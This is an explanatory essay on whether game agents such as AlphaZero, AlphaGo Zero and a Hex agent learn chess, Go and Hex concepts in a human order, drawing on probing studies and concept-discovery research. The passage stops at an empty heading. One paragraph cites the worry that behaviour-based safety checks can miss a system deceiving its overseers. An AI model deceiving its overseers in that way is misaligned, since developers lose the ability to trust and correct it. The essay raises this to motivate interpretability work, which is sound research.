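# Does a human-like learning order lead AI agents to human-like concepts?

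## What would it mean for an agent to learn like a human and end up thinking like one?

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. It learned roughly what the pieces are worth before it learned to keep its king safe. Human beginners also start with piece values. This similarity suggests, but doesn't establish, that an agent that learns a game in the order people do will end up thinking about it as people do, only better.

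The evidence on AlphaZero's order of learning comes from *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), which examined the program at many points in its training. AlphaZero never saw a human game. If it learned piece values and king safety on its own, and in a human-like order, then perhaps the rest of its knowledge is human-like too. This inference is somewhat plausible, but it depends heavily on what counts as the order in which people learn and on what it takes for a program to have a concept.

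### How AlphaZero trains

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a tree search. The network takes in a chess position as an array of numbers and returns a probability for each possible move (the policy, **p**) and an estimate of the result (the value, *v*, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win). The tree search explores possible continuations before the program moves.

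Between the network's input and its outputs lie twenty layers, and each layer turns the numbers from the layer below into 16,384 new ones, called activations. The pattern of activations for a given position is the network's representation of that position. What the network computes depends on its parameters, adjustable numbers that start out random. Training then repeats a loop, for which McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, the longer preprint of the 2022 paper, give the settings:

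1. The tree search runs 800 simulated continuations from the current position. It favours moves that the network rates as probable, that lead to high values and that it has rarely tried so far. The share of visits each move receives gives a new set of move probabilities, **π**, which is generally a better guide than the network's first guess.
2. The program chooses moves for both sides from **π**, with some added randomness so that games differ, until the game ends with a result *z*: +1, 0 or −1.
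3. The positions go into a store of the latest million, each with its **π** and its *z*.
4. A gradient update draws 4,096 positions from the store, compares the network's outputs with **π** and *z*, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error.
5. After every 1,000 updates, the newer network takes over the self-play, and the program saves a copy of it. These copies are the checkpoints.

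The error that the updates reduce is

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term grows when the network predicts the wrong result for the game, and the second when its move probabilities differ from those of the search. The last term discourages large values of the parameters θ. The loop improves play because the network learns to imitate the search, and the next search then uses the better network. In the original run, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional chess engine, after four hours of training.

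No term in the formula rewards resemblance to people, and the program starts with only the rules. Any resemblance must therefore come from the game, the design of the network and the learning procedure, or the way researchers look for it. Researchers can use the checkpoints to check for resemblance by running the same tests on the network after 16,000 updates, after 32,000 and at the end of training.

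### Two definitions of a concept

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a function that takes a chess position and returns a number. Their simplest example returns 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Other concepts score the position on a scale, for example by how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's. Many come from Stockfish 8, whose programmers had written formulas for king safety, threats and material (the total worth of the pieces). The team wrote 116 more.

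This definition makes measurement easy, because a computer can apply the function to 100,000 positions without a human judge. But it also admits functions that don't help anyone play, such as one that counts the knights on the left half of the board, and it covers only ideas that somebody has already written down.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead define a concept as a unit of knowledge. It is knowledge because it helps with some task, and a unit because it contains nothing irrelevant. In their everyday example, a person who grasps the concept of a beak can pick out beaks on birds they have never seen. To test a concept, they have an agent that lacks it study examples, then check whether the agent does better on new positions of the same type. The concept doesn't need a name, which matters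 when searching for concepts people don't know yet.

The second definition, having reusable knowledge that helps to choose or evaluate moves, is closer to what people mean by thinking in concepts. The functions are most useful for detecting such knowledge, mainly with linear probes.

### What a probe can show

A linear probe is a simple weighted sum that tries to reproduce a concept's score from the network's activations. Suppose a layer had three activations instead of 16,384, and a chess engine had scored four positions for king safety (the numbers are invented):

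| Position | Activation 1 | Activation 2 | Activation 3 | King-safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| D (held back) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 1 |

A researcher fits the probe on positions A, B and C and finds that twice the first activation minus the third gives the right score for each. This is weak evidence, because three free weights can match almost any three scores. The researcher then tests the probe on position D, which was not used in the fitting. The probe predicts 2 × 2 − 3 = 1, which is correct, so the layer seems to carry information about king safety.

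McGrath and colleagues did this with about 100,000 positions from human games and tested each probe on 30,000 others. They repeated the process for every concept, at every layer and at a series of checkpoints. They also ran probes on the raw board input and on an untrained network. Those comparisons are necessary because some concepts are easy to read off the board itself, and a good probe score for those concepts is not evidence of learning.

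Now suppose that everything after this layer reads only activation 2. The probe is as accurate as before, but changing activations 1 and 3 would not alter any move, because the network does not use the information in them. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the problem to the method itself. The researcher trains the probe separately, after the network has finished learning, and without reference to the network's own task. Belinkov describes experiments in which a probe could learn to predict a property that was useless for the network's task.

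This happens in real networks. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image network to count black shapes, then copied activations from one image's run into another's to see whether the answer changed. In the last layers, probes could read the count with over 90% accuracy from the parts of the representation that correspond to the shapes, but swapping those parts did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly, but the swaps changed the answer. In earlier work on language, reviewed in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), researchers erased the information that probes had found and measured the effect on performance. A probe's accuracy did not reliably predict how much the network depended on the information.

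A probe may also detect something that only correlates with the concept. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes cannot rule this out for concepts such as king safety. A failed probe also does not prove that a concept is absent, because the network may encode it in a form that no weighted sum can recover. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes this point about language models.

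Evidence that an agent uses a concept has to come from something other than probes. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied an AlphaZero-type agent for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Besides probing the agent, they built positions that it could win only by playing the moves a particular concept requires. Passing such a test shows that the agent can act as the concept requires, but Lovering and colleagues did not test whether the activations the probe found are responsible.

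### Which human order?

People do not acquire a game's ideas in a single sequence, and an agent can follow one human sequence while departing from another.

An individual learner's path begins with the first lesson. Piece values come early, partly because they are simple and useful and partly because teachers introduce them early, so the order reflects both what is easy to learn and what people have decided to teach.

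The ladder of player ranks compares different people at one moment, for example to find what strong club players handle well that weaker ones do not. This order is convenient to measure because large numbers of games exist at every level. But today's masters need not have passed through the habits of today's average players as they improved.

The history of the game is the order in which the community of players found and accepted ideas, and for chess the records go back about five centuries. McGrath and colleagues point out that those records mostly show relatively expert players pooling their knowledge, whereas AlphaZero's training includes a beginner phase and follows a single evolving strategy. They found that AlphaZero learns piece values early, as beginners do, but does not retrace the history of opening play.

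Anyone who claims that an agent learned "like a human" therefore has to specify both the human sequence and how the agent's learning is measured. In Hex, Lovering and colleagues found that the agent began to pass their playing tests before probes could read the same concepts from its network, because the tree search found the right moves first. When a concept "arrives" therefore depends on whether one tests the network alone or the network and search together.

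### Three ways to end up human-like

In the weakest sense, an agent thinks like a human if it has the same concepts. A fully trained chess program that represents and uses king safety, mobility and piece values is human-like in this sense, whatever other concepts it has.

It is a further matter whether those concepts carry the same weight in decisions. Two players can agree about what a queen is worth and disagree about when to give one up. To estimate the weights, McGrath and colleagues tried to reproduce AlphaZero's value output from human concepts alone, with the formula

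*v̂* = tanh(**w** · **c** + *b*)

Here **c** lists the concept scores for a position, **w** their weights and *b* a constant, while tanh squeezes the total into the range from −1 to 1. When the list held only differences in piece counts, the weights of the pieces relative to a pawn came out close to the textbook values. This agreement covers only the pieces' relative values. AlphaZero can rank the pieces in the usual way and still put less emphasis on material than human players do, as Schut and colleagues observe. The fitted weights also share a weakness with probes. They show which concepts predict the network's evaluation, but the network may reach that evaluation in another way.

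The most demanding kind of likeness requires that neither side have concepts the other lacks. Schut and colleagues draw this as two overlapping circles, *H* for what humans know and *M* for what the machine knows. Shared concepts lie in the overlap. Machine-only concepts, which the best human players lacked when researchers found them, lie in *M* but outside *H*. The standard example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor at Go, and the champion Lee Sedol. It was a strong move that surprised both Lee and the commentators. Human-only concepts are ones people have but the agent lacks or applies unreliably. For example, the Hex agent sometimes filled "dead" cells, which cannot affect the result and which human players learn to leave alone. A machine-only concept becomes a shared one as soon as people learn it.

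### A weak claim and a strong one

The tempting inference can now take two forms. Let *O* stand for a human-like order of learning and *F* for one of the three kinds of final likeness. The weak claim is that early resemblance raises the odds of final resemblance:

P(*F* | *O*) > P(*F* | not *O*)

The strong claim is that it guarantees it, so that P(*F* | *O*) = 1.

An agent that clearly learned in a human-like order but finished without the likeness in question would refute the strong claim. The result can differ between kinds of likeness. For example, an agent that started with piece values and ended with machine-only concepts would show that a human-like order does not guarantee a matching stock of concepts, but it would leave open whether the familiar concepts are always present. Agents that fit the strong claim would lend it some support, but no number of them could establish a guarantee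 without an argument for why the order forces the outcome.

The best test of the weak claim would compare many agents trained on the same game, some of which learned in a human-like order and some of which did not. The claim would gain support if the first group ended up closer to people, and lose support if both groups ended up equally close. Studying a single agent, however closely, provides only half of this comparison. Retraining AlphaZero does not obviously help, because McGrath and colleagues saw its concepts develop in much the same way in a second run.

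Probes can detect only concepts that somebody has specified, so a study that relies on them is biased toward finding human concepts at the end of training, whatever else the network contains. McGrath and colleagues also broke the activations down into recurring patterns without specifying any concepts in advance, and most of the patterns in the later layers remained unexplained.

The weak claim could be true even if learning order only predicts an agent's final concepts and doesn't cause them. Chess itself may make piece values both easy to learn early and permanently useful. We would roughly expect this if games contain natural abstractions, which are summaries that many different learners would come to use because of how the game is built.

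The answer matters beyond board games because AI systems have become more capable faster than researchers have learned to explain them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call this the interpretability gap, and warn that safety measures based on behaviour alone can miss a system that deceives its overseers. If agents that began by learning like humans were likely to end up thinking like them, early checkpoints could help developers judge whether they would be able to follow the finished system's reasoning. If not, the same checkpoints could give developers false confidence, and they might keep describing the system in familiar terms after its decisions had come to depend on something else.

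## How closely do self-taught game agents follow the human order?

In chess, AlphaZero followed the human order only roughly. It began to use material before king safety, as human beginners do, but many of its other concepts appeared at about the same time, and its openings did not develop the way human openings did. In Go and Hex, similar agents learned some beginners' ideas late or in no clear order.

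### When human concepts appeared in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues followed AlphaZero through a million training updates. Their concepts included 93 scores from Stockfish 8, many of which rate the same feature separately for different phases of the game. The 116 concepts they programmed themselves are mostly narrower. Examples are whether a knight attacks two more valuable pieces at once and whether the opponent threatens mate in one move.

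With so many activations in each layer, an unrestricted probe could easily latch on to chance patterns. The team therefore used sparse probes, which incur a penalty for every activation they rely on. Fitting one means choosing the weights *w* that minimise

mean of (predicted score − true score)² + λ Σ|*wᵢ*|

When λ is large, most weights are zero, so the probe can use only a small part of the layer to predict the concept. The team scored each probe on new positions by *r*², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average. For yes-or-no concepts, they rescaled accuracy so that coin-flipping scores 0 and a probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8. Probes fitted to random numbers scored zero everywhere, so the method does not find concepts in arbitrary data.

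Most probes did poorly at every layer early in training, and accuracy for many concepts began to climb at around 32,000 updates. Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position became easier to read after 16,000 updates, and by 64,000 a probe on the tenth layer reached an *r*² above 0.75. Accuracy usually rose through the first ten layers and then stayed flat, though for some concepts it fell again in late layers. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) also describes this late drop. A few concepts, many of them involving pawns, never became readable. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the sparsity penalty is part of the reason, because there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces.

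A readable concept need not affect the evaluation, so the team also tracked the weights in the formula that predicts AlphaZero's value output from human concepts. They used six Stockfish scores (material, imbalance, king safety, mobility, space and threats) and put them on a common scale so that the weights were comparable. Together with the probes and the opening moves, these weights give the following timeline:

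| Updates | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material and space first have weights reliably different from zero |
| after 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility do too, but their weights are small |
| 10,000–30,000 | Material becomes a strong predictor of the value output |
| 25,000–60,000 | Standard openings replace near-random first moves |
| 32,000 onwards | The weights of king safety, threats and mobility rise substantially |
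| after 128,000 | Piece values settle close to the textbook ones |

The first two rows come from the 2022 paper, in which McGrath and colleagues averaged over three training runs. In their 2021 preprint, they dated the use of material to 16,000 updates and that of king safety, threats and mobility to 32,000. Material comes before king safety in both versions. Space, a measure of how many safe squares a player has behind the centre, emerged late in the preprint but is one of the first two concepts to matter in the paper. Beginners don't usually study space alongside piece values, so the corrected timeline is slightly less human-like than the original.

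The place of piece values in AlphaZero's learning order also depends on whether they are dated by first use or by when they settled. Textbooks value a knight or bishop at three pawns, a rook at five and a queen at nine, and a beginner can learn these values in the first lesson. AlphaZero used material before king safety, but was still adjusting the values of the pieces long after it had begun to use king safety.

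The network's opening preferences changed quickly. For the first 25,000 updates it gave all twenty of White's first moves similar probabilities. It then came to favor 1. e4 and 1. d4, which advance the king's pawn and the queen's pawn two squares, with 1. e4 taking hold within about 10,000 updates, or 1% of the training run. It gave Black's four most familiar replies to 1. e4 a combined probability of 20% at the start, which is what equal odds across Black's twenty moves would give, and 80% by 60,000 updates. McGrath and colleagues suggest that good opening moves bring a tangible advantage only once the network has learned enough about piece values. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but they did not test it by altering what the network had learned. They also warn that the timing depends on the training settings and would shift if self-play switched to newer copies of the network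 more or less often. A comparison with people can therefore use the order of these events but not the number of updates between them.

### A world champion's reading of the games

Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007 and a co-author of the study, examined the same period without probes. The team had checkpoints from a single training run play each other, with 100 games per pairing. Before seeing the other results, Kramnik described how the checkpoints differed.

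The 32,000-update version won all 100 games against the 16,000-update version. Kramnik thought the weaker version had only a crude grasp of material and entered exchanges that lost pieces. The 64,000-update version then beat the 32,000-update version 79 times and lost once. He thought the main difference here was king safety. The earlier version underestimated its opponent's attacks and long-term sacrifices, and overestimated its own attacks. The 128,000-update version won 52 games against the 64,000-update version and lost 8. It was better at judging which attacks would succeed, so it could accept sacrificed material, defend, and win with the extra pieces.

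This matches the order of the weights, and the agreement is some evidence because Kramnik did not know about them. But he was one expert reading games from one run, and experts tend to describe differences in play using ideas that already have names. He also found the 64,000-update version somewhat stronger in all aspects, so king safety may have been the most visible of many simultaneous improvements.

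### Did tactics come before positional play?

Kramnik also had the impression that AlphaZero learned tactics before positional play. Tactics are short sequences that win material or force mate, while positional play aims at advantages that become useful many moves later. Doggers remarks in the Chess.com article *How AlphaZero Learns Chess* that this order feels similar to how people learn.

McGrath and colleagues give a plausible reason for it. An untrained network rates all moves about equally, so the tree search spreads its simulations thinly. If every position had 30 candidate moves, there would be 900 possible two-move sequences, too many for 800 simulations to cover. If the network had learned to discard all but three candidates, there would be only 243 five-move sequences, and the same 800 simulations could cover them all. The search can explore long-term plans only after the network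 has learned to ignore bad moves.

To test the idea, Kramnik chose ten tactical openings, such as the Najdorf Sicilian, and ten positional ones, such as the Queen's Gambit Declined. Chess theorists regard all twenty as equal for both sides. Successive checkpoints played 100 games from each opening at about one second per move. The team converted the results into Elo, a scale of playing strength on which a 75-point advantage gives an expected score of about 0.6.

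| Later v earlier version | Openings | Won | Drawn | Lost | Estimated Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 v 32,000 | Tactical | 82.3% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 365 |
| 64,000 v 32,000 | Positional | 76.6% | 22.2% | 1.2% | 343 |
| 128,000 v 64,000 | Tactical | 53.7% | 33.8% | 12.5% | 152 |
| 128,000 v 64,000 | Positional | 37.8% | 58.4% | 3.8% | 123 |

The difference between 365 and 343 is very small. If a draw counts as half a point, the 64,000-update version scored 89.1% in the tactical openings and 87.7% in the positional ones. If the games were independent, that gap of 1.4 percentage points would have a standard error of about 1.1, so chance could easily have produced it. Between 64,000 and 128,000 updates, the gap is 3.6 points with a standard error of about 1.4, which is harder to attribute to chance. But games that start from the same ten openings are not really independent, and different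 openings might have changed the result.

The 128,000-update version also drew most of its positional games and lost hardly any. Quiet openings may produce more draws between unequal players, which would lower the estimated gain whatever the two versions had learned. If tactics came first, the positional gain should also catch up later, and over these two intervals it didn't. McGrath and colleagues call the result circumstantial evidence and only one potential explanation of the numbers. That seems right, and the evidence is too weak to establish a second human-like step after material and king safety.

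### Five centuries of first moves

The comparison with chess history goes against the human-like picture. McGrath and colleagues compared how widely AlphaZero and human players spread their choice of first move, using entropy:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the probability of move *i*, and the result is in bits. A player who chooses equally among four first moves has an entropy of 2 bits. If the player picks one of them 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. A player who always makes the same first move has an entropy of zero. Raising 2 to the power *H* converts the entropy to an equivalent number of equally likely moves, which is 4 in the first example and about 1.2 in the second.

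The entropy of AlphaZero's first move started at 4.32 bits, equivalent to choosing evenly among all twenty legal moves. After a million updates, it had fallen to 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits in three training runs, or about seven to eight moves. In human play, entropy rose over time. It was only 0.33 bits in games recorded between 1400 and 1800, because nearly everyone opened with 1. e4. By the end of the twentieth century, it had reached 1.87 bits in top-level play, equivalent to between three and four moves.

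McGrath and colleagues say the reason for the difference is unclear. Some of it follows from where the two records start. With twenty moves to choose from, the maximum entropy is 4.32 bits, so AlphaZero's could only fall. The human record starts with people who already had a favourite move, and nobody wrote down how the first players of modern chess experimented. The figure of 0.33 bits also comes from just 135 games, the oldest played in Valencia in 1475. The end points are not quite comparable either. The human figure describes the choices of many players, while AlphaZero's describes a single network, and the randomness in its self-play games keeps some probability on every move.

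The order in which good moves became popular is more informative, and AlphaZero did not follow the human order even approximately. People relied on 1. e4 for centuries before 1. d4 rivalled it, whereas AlphaZero took up both in the same short period. Human experts were slow to appreciate the Berlin defence to the Ruy Lopez, a classic opening. Some AlphaZero training runs adopted it quickly, while others settled on the traditional reply.

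It is less clear whether AlphaZero departed from a human *way of learning*. Nenad Tomašev, who co-wrote the study, told Doggers that he wondered whether chess theory would develop in the same way if history restarted. Researchers can retrain AlphaZero repeatedly, but they have only one human history to compare it with. The long popularity of 1. e4 could reflect how people learn, or it could be an accident of fashion.

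### Corner sequences and ladders in Go

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture enemy stones by enclosing them. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017 shortly before AlphaZero, learned the game by self-play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how its play changed during a training run of about three days and 4.9 million games.

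After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero focused greedily on capturing stones, which its developers compare to how a human beginner plays. By 19 hours it had learned the fundamentals of territory, influence, and life and death (whether a group of stones can permanently avoid capture). At 70 hours it played balanced games with several battles at once. At this level of detail, the order would be familiar to a Go teacher.

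Corner play allows a closer comparison because professionals have worked out standard sequences, called joseki, in which both sides get a reasonable result. AlphaGo Zero discovered at least five joseki on its own, but its preferences kept changing. At ten hours it preferred a weak corner sequence. At 47 hours it most often played the 3-3 invasion, which is common in professional games. It later preferred a new variation that professionals had not known. An observer who stopped watching at 47 hours could reasonably have concluded that the program was converging on professional practice.

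Ladders are a clearer exception to the human order. In a ladder, one player threatens to capture a stone, and each attempt to escape leaves the growing group one move from capture again. The chase zigzags across the board until the group reaches the edge and is captured, or reaches a friendly stone that saves it. Ladders are among the first things that people learn about Go. AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training, which surprised Silver and colleagues.

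*ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019), an open version of AlphaZero for Go trained on about 20 million self-play games, also had difficulty with ladders. It learned ladder moves slowly and never fully mastered them, although an earlier prototype had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. Tian and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the amount of lookahead that ladders require. A ladder can run for dozens of moves before its outcome shows on the board. Because nearly every move is forced, a person can trace the diagonal by eye instead of calculating most of the moves. If this is the reason, these agents should depart from the human order wherever a long but simple chain of moves decides the outcome.

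Tian and colleagues also found that their agent learned good middle-game and endgame moves at almost the same rate. One of their rating methods showed the agent's play getting worse between 300,000 and 400,000 updates. If an agent's play can get worse during training, it may also lose a concept and learn it again, which a timeline with one date per concept would not show.

### Search before network in Hex

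The Hex study by Lovering and colleagues is in some ways a better test of learning order, because it dated the learning of each concept twice, once with probes and once with positions the agent had to play. The researchers examined 21 checkpoints of an agent trained on a 9×9 board and tested nine concepts from guides for human players. The simplest is the bridge, two stones of one colour with two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one cell, the player takes the other and connects the stones. Others include larger connections of this kind, links to the edge of the board, and Hex's version of ladders.

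The team generated 2,500 boards per concept for the probes and used 100 boards per concept for the playing tests. A probe can sometimes succeed because of how the data are arranged, so the team also fitted probes to boards with shuffled cells and subtracted their accuracy from the accuracy on real boards.

The agent began to do better on the playing tests about halfway through training, and by the end it could use all seven connection and ladder concepts to win. It was less reliable with cells that are not worth filling, and still made pointless moves in about a quarter of those tests. Lovering and colleagues saw no obvious order in how the agent learned the concepts, with simple and complex ones developing in parallel.

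The network receives the board's cells as a flat list and has to learn which of them touch, something a human player sees at a glance. Its first layer began to reflect this layout at about the same time as the network was learning the other concepts, rather than earlier. With only 21 checkpoints, a short period in which the basics came first could have gone unnoticed, but a long one would probably have shown up.

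The probes lagged behind the search, and the network also passed the tests later when it played without search. The network probably forms a representation of each pattern while learning to imitate the search's winning moves.

Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search discovers concepts first, but this claim is stronger than their evidence supports. In a forced position, a search can calculate the winning reply without recognising a pattern that applies to other boards. The researchers also acknowledge that an agent could pass all of their tests for connections just by blocking an opponent who was about to win. The safer conclusion is that the agent often played the right moves before its network had a readable representation of the reason for them. Someone who learns the bridge from a book, by contrast, learns the pattern before the moves.

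The chess timeline describes AlphaZero's network without its search. If chess works like Hex, the full program may have defended its king sensibly before king safety gained much weight in the network's evaluation.

### What the probes could not find

Because probes look only for concepts that people have already named, they can estimate what share of human concepts an agent has, but not what share of the agent's concepts are human. Suppose that 180 of the 209 concepts on the chess list turned out to be readable. If the network used 200 concepts in total, 90% of its knowledge would be familiar. If it used 2,000, the familiar part would be 9%. The probes would return the same scores in both cases. (The figures of 180, 200 and 2,000 are invented.)

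The human concepts tested so far seem to leave much of AlphaZero's computation unexplained. Probe accuracy for most concepts stops rising around the tenth of the twenty layers. McGrath and colleagues infer that their list of concepts covers only the earlier layers, and that the later ones either select moves or compute something not on the list. The later layers also contain unexplained activation patterns, but some of these may be familiar ideas in an awkward form, or by-products of the method, which required the team to fix the number of patterns in advance, at 36 per layer.

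A probe's errors can reveal a little of what the list leaves out. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where their probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation was furthest off. In all 12 extreme cases where the probe was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Many of these positions were midway through a queen exchange. Stockfish's formula can ignore a half-finished exchange because Stockfish's search will play it out, but AlphaZero's search may stop partway, so its network has to look slightly ahead. This difference was not on the list, and the team found it only by examining the probe's errors.

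The choice of positions probably also biases the results. McGrath and colleagues took all their positions from human games, which kept the test the same at every checkpoint. But a concept that matters mainly in positions people rarely reach would rarely show up in such a sample.

Researchers can also measure learning without using named concepts. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) measures an agent's error on up to 100,000 individual positions, and contrasts this with the few hand-crafted concepts in the chess study. Such a measure covers whatever the agent learns, named or not. It can show which positions an agent handles better after more training, but not what idea made the difference, so it cannot settle whether the idea is a human one. Schut and colleagues make the related point that people who study AlphaZero's games by hand see the machine's knowledge through human knowledge,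 which limits what they can discover.

The same limit applies to the order of learning, because researchers can only date the concepts they probe for. The finding that AlphaZero used material before king safety gives only the relative order of two concepts it shares with humans. Kramnik told Doggers that AlphaZero seems to find meaning in certain patterns that make little sense to humans. If he is right, the network could have learned some of those patterns before it used material, and the timeline would not show it.

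## What chess concepts did AlphaZero have that grandmasters lacked?

AlphaZero probably combined familiar chess ideas in ways that even world champions did not. It is less certain that AlphaZero had concepts made of unfamiliar ideas. The best evidence comes from Schut and colleagues, who searched the network for concepts without starting from a list of human ones, then tried to teach some of them to four top grandmasters. All four solved a larger share of AlphaZero's puzzles afterwards, but the study was too small to show how much of the gain came from the concepts.

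### Finding a concept without naming it

To find these concepts, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues started with positions that AlphaZero came to handle differently late in training. They compared two versions of the program 75 Elo apart and kept the positions from AlphaZero's games in which the two networks rated different moves as best. According to the paper's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the weaker version was the checkpoint after 512,000 updates, and 1,308 games yielded 3,974 positions. McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero had long been using material and king safety by that stage, so the disagreements probably involve something subtler.

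AlphaZero then runs its tree search from each position, producing a preferred line of play and other lines with lower values or fewer visits. The researchers treat the preferred line as a plan and assume that at least one concept motivates it. The plan may increase piece activity, for example, or prevent the loss of a piece. The researchers discard pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts, because the choice between them may be arbitrary.

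In this method, a concept is a list of weights **v**, with one weight for each activation in a layer. As with a linear probe, the weighted sum of a position's activations gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. But nobody knows the concept in advance, so there are no labelled examples to fit the weights to. The researchers instead require the score to be higher along the preferred line than along the worse ones:

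minimise ‖**v**‖₁ such that **v** · **z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**ₜ,ⱼ⁻ for all *t* ≤ *T* and *j* ≤ *J*

Here **z**ₜ⁺ stands for the activations at step *t* of the preferred line, and **z**ₜ,ⱼ⁻ for those at step *t* of a worse line that branches off at step *j*. *T* is the length of the lines, and *J*, the latest branching point, is usually five steps before the end. ‖**v**‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Keeping it small drives most weights to zero, as the penalty in sparse probes does. For plans that prevent something, the inequality is reversed.

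Suppose a layer had three activations (the numbers are invented). At the first step they are (2, 1, 4) in the preferred line and (2, 3, 1) in the worse one, and at the second step they are (3, 1, 5) and (1, 2, 2). Suppose also that the scores must differ by at least 3, since without a minimum gap, weights of all zeros would satisfy the formula. The weights (0, 0, 1) work because the third activation is 3 higher in the preferred line at both steps. The weights (1, 0, 1) also work, but the method picks (0, 0, 1) because those weights add up to 1 instead of 2.

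A real layer has 16,384 weights to adjust and usually far fewer inequalities to satisfy, so a solution can exist even when no single idea explains the plan. Schut and colleagues accept that many of their vectors represent known concepts, or fit only the position they came from. To test whether a vector applies more widely, they look for "prototypes", other positions in which the same weights separate AlphaZero's preferred line from a worse one.

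In one prototype, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack Black's weakened king, and most players would capture on h5 with a rook to continue the attack. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to c1 and regroups its pieces on the other side of the board. This plan is slow and takes pressure off the king, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. The researchers describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

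### Can another network learn it?

The first filter keeps only concepts that an earlier checkpoint can learn from examples. For each concept, the team picks a student, which is the latest checkpoint that chooses the same top move as the fully trained network in fewer than 20% of the test positions. The team trains the student on some of the prototypes to bring its move probabilities closer to those of the fully trained network. It then counts how often the two networks choose the same move in prototypes left out of the training.

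Any lesson from a much stronger player might help, so the team also trained the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, again with the teacher's moves. The random positions helped much less. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student taken after 16,000 updates learned the concept to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 updates of self-play.

These results show that the prototypes are good teaching material, but they don't show that the student learned what separates the two late versions. Even 250,000 updates is far fewer than the 512,000 after which the weaker version still chose other moves. When tested on random positions, students trained on a concept's prototypes also did better than students trained on random positions. So some of what the prototypes taught was useful in general, although the students learned the concept's own positions faster.

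This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate vectors. Schut and colleagues attribute this to the rule for choosing the student, which depends on how little a checkpoint knows before the lesson. The figure therefore does not measure how many concepts students were taught but failed to learn.

### What counted as new

The second filter compares AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. To decide which layers to search, the team ran 17,184 positions from each source through AlphaZero's network and calculated the rank of the resulting activations, which is the number of independent directions in which they vary. Two activations that always rise and fall together add only one to the rank.

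| Part of the network | Rank, human games | Rank, AlphaZero's games | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

Layer 19 is the last layer of the network's main body, and layer 23 is in the part that produces the policy. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games fill 412 more directions than human games do, or about 5%. A more varied set of positions could produce this gap without any new concepts. Schut and colleagues reply that AlphaZero's games have a slightly lower rank at the input, which suggests that variety is not the cause. This evidence is not conclusive, because the input rank treats the board as a flat list of numbers, and two sets of games could have the same rank while differing in how often particular combinations of pieces occur.

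The researchers call rank an informal proxy for the number of concepts. It is a loose one because it counts any independent variation, however small or useless. AlphaZero's larger total also does not mean that its directions include all the human ones, since human games may vary along some directions where AlphaZero's games do not.

To judge a single concept, the team asks how well it can rebuild the vector **v** from the main directions of each set of games:

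novelty = minᵦ ‖**v** − Σ βᵢ**h**ᵢ‖² − minᵧ ‖**v** − Σ γᵢ**a**ᵢ‖²

The vectors **h**ᵢ are the first *k* main directions in the activations from human games, and the vectors **a**ᵢ are those from AlphaZero's games. The coefficients βᵢ and γᵢ weight these directions so that each sum is as close as possible to **v**. Each half of the formula is the remaining squared error, so a positive score means that the directions from AlphaZero's games approximate the concept better than those from human games.

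In an example with only two activations and *k* = 1, the concept is **v** = (3, 4), the main human direction is (1, 0) and AlphaZero's is (0, 1). The human direction can reproduce only the 3, which leaves a squared error of 4² = 16. AlphaZero's direction can reproduce only the 4, which leaves an error of 3² = 9. The novelty score is the difference, 7. The team accepted a concept only if its score was positive for every value of *k* they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original vectors.

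The novelty score measures which directions appear in games, as AlphaZero's network represents them, rather than what grandmasters know, so an idea that strong players understand but rarely get to use could pass as new. The vectors also come from AlphaZero's own games, which favors AlphaZero's side of the formula. According to *Diversifying AI* (2023), AlphaZero had already influenced the style of professional players, so human players may have picked up some of its ideas before anyone tested for them.

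### Four grandmasters and their puzzles

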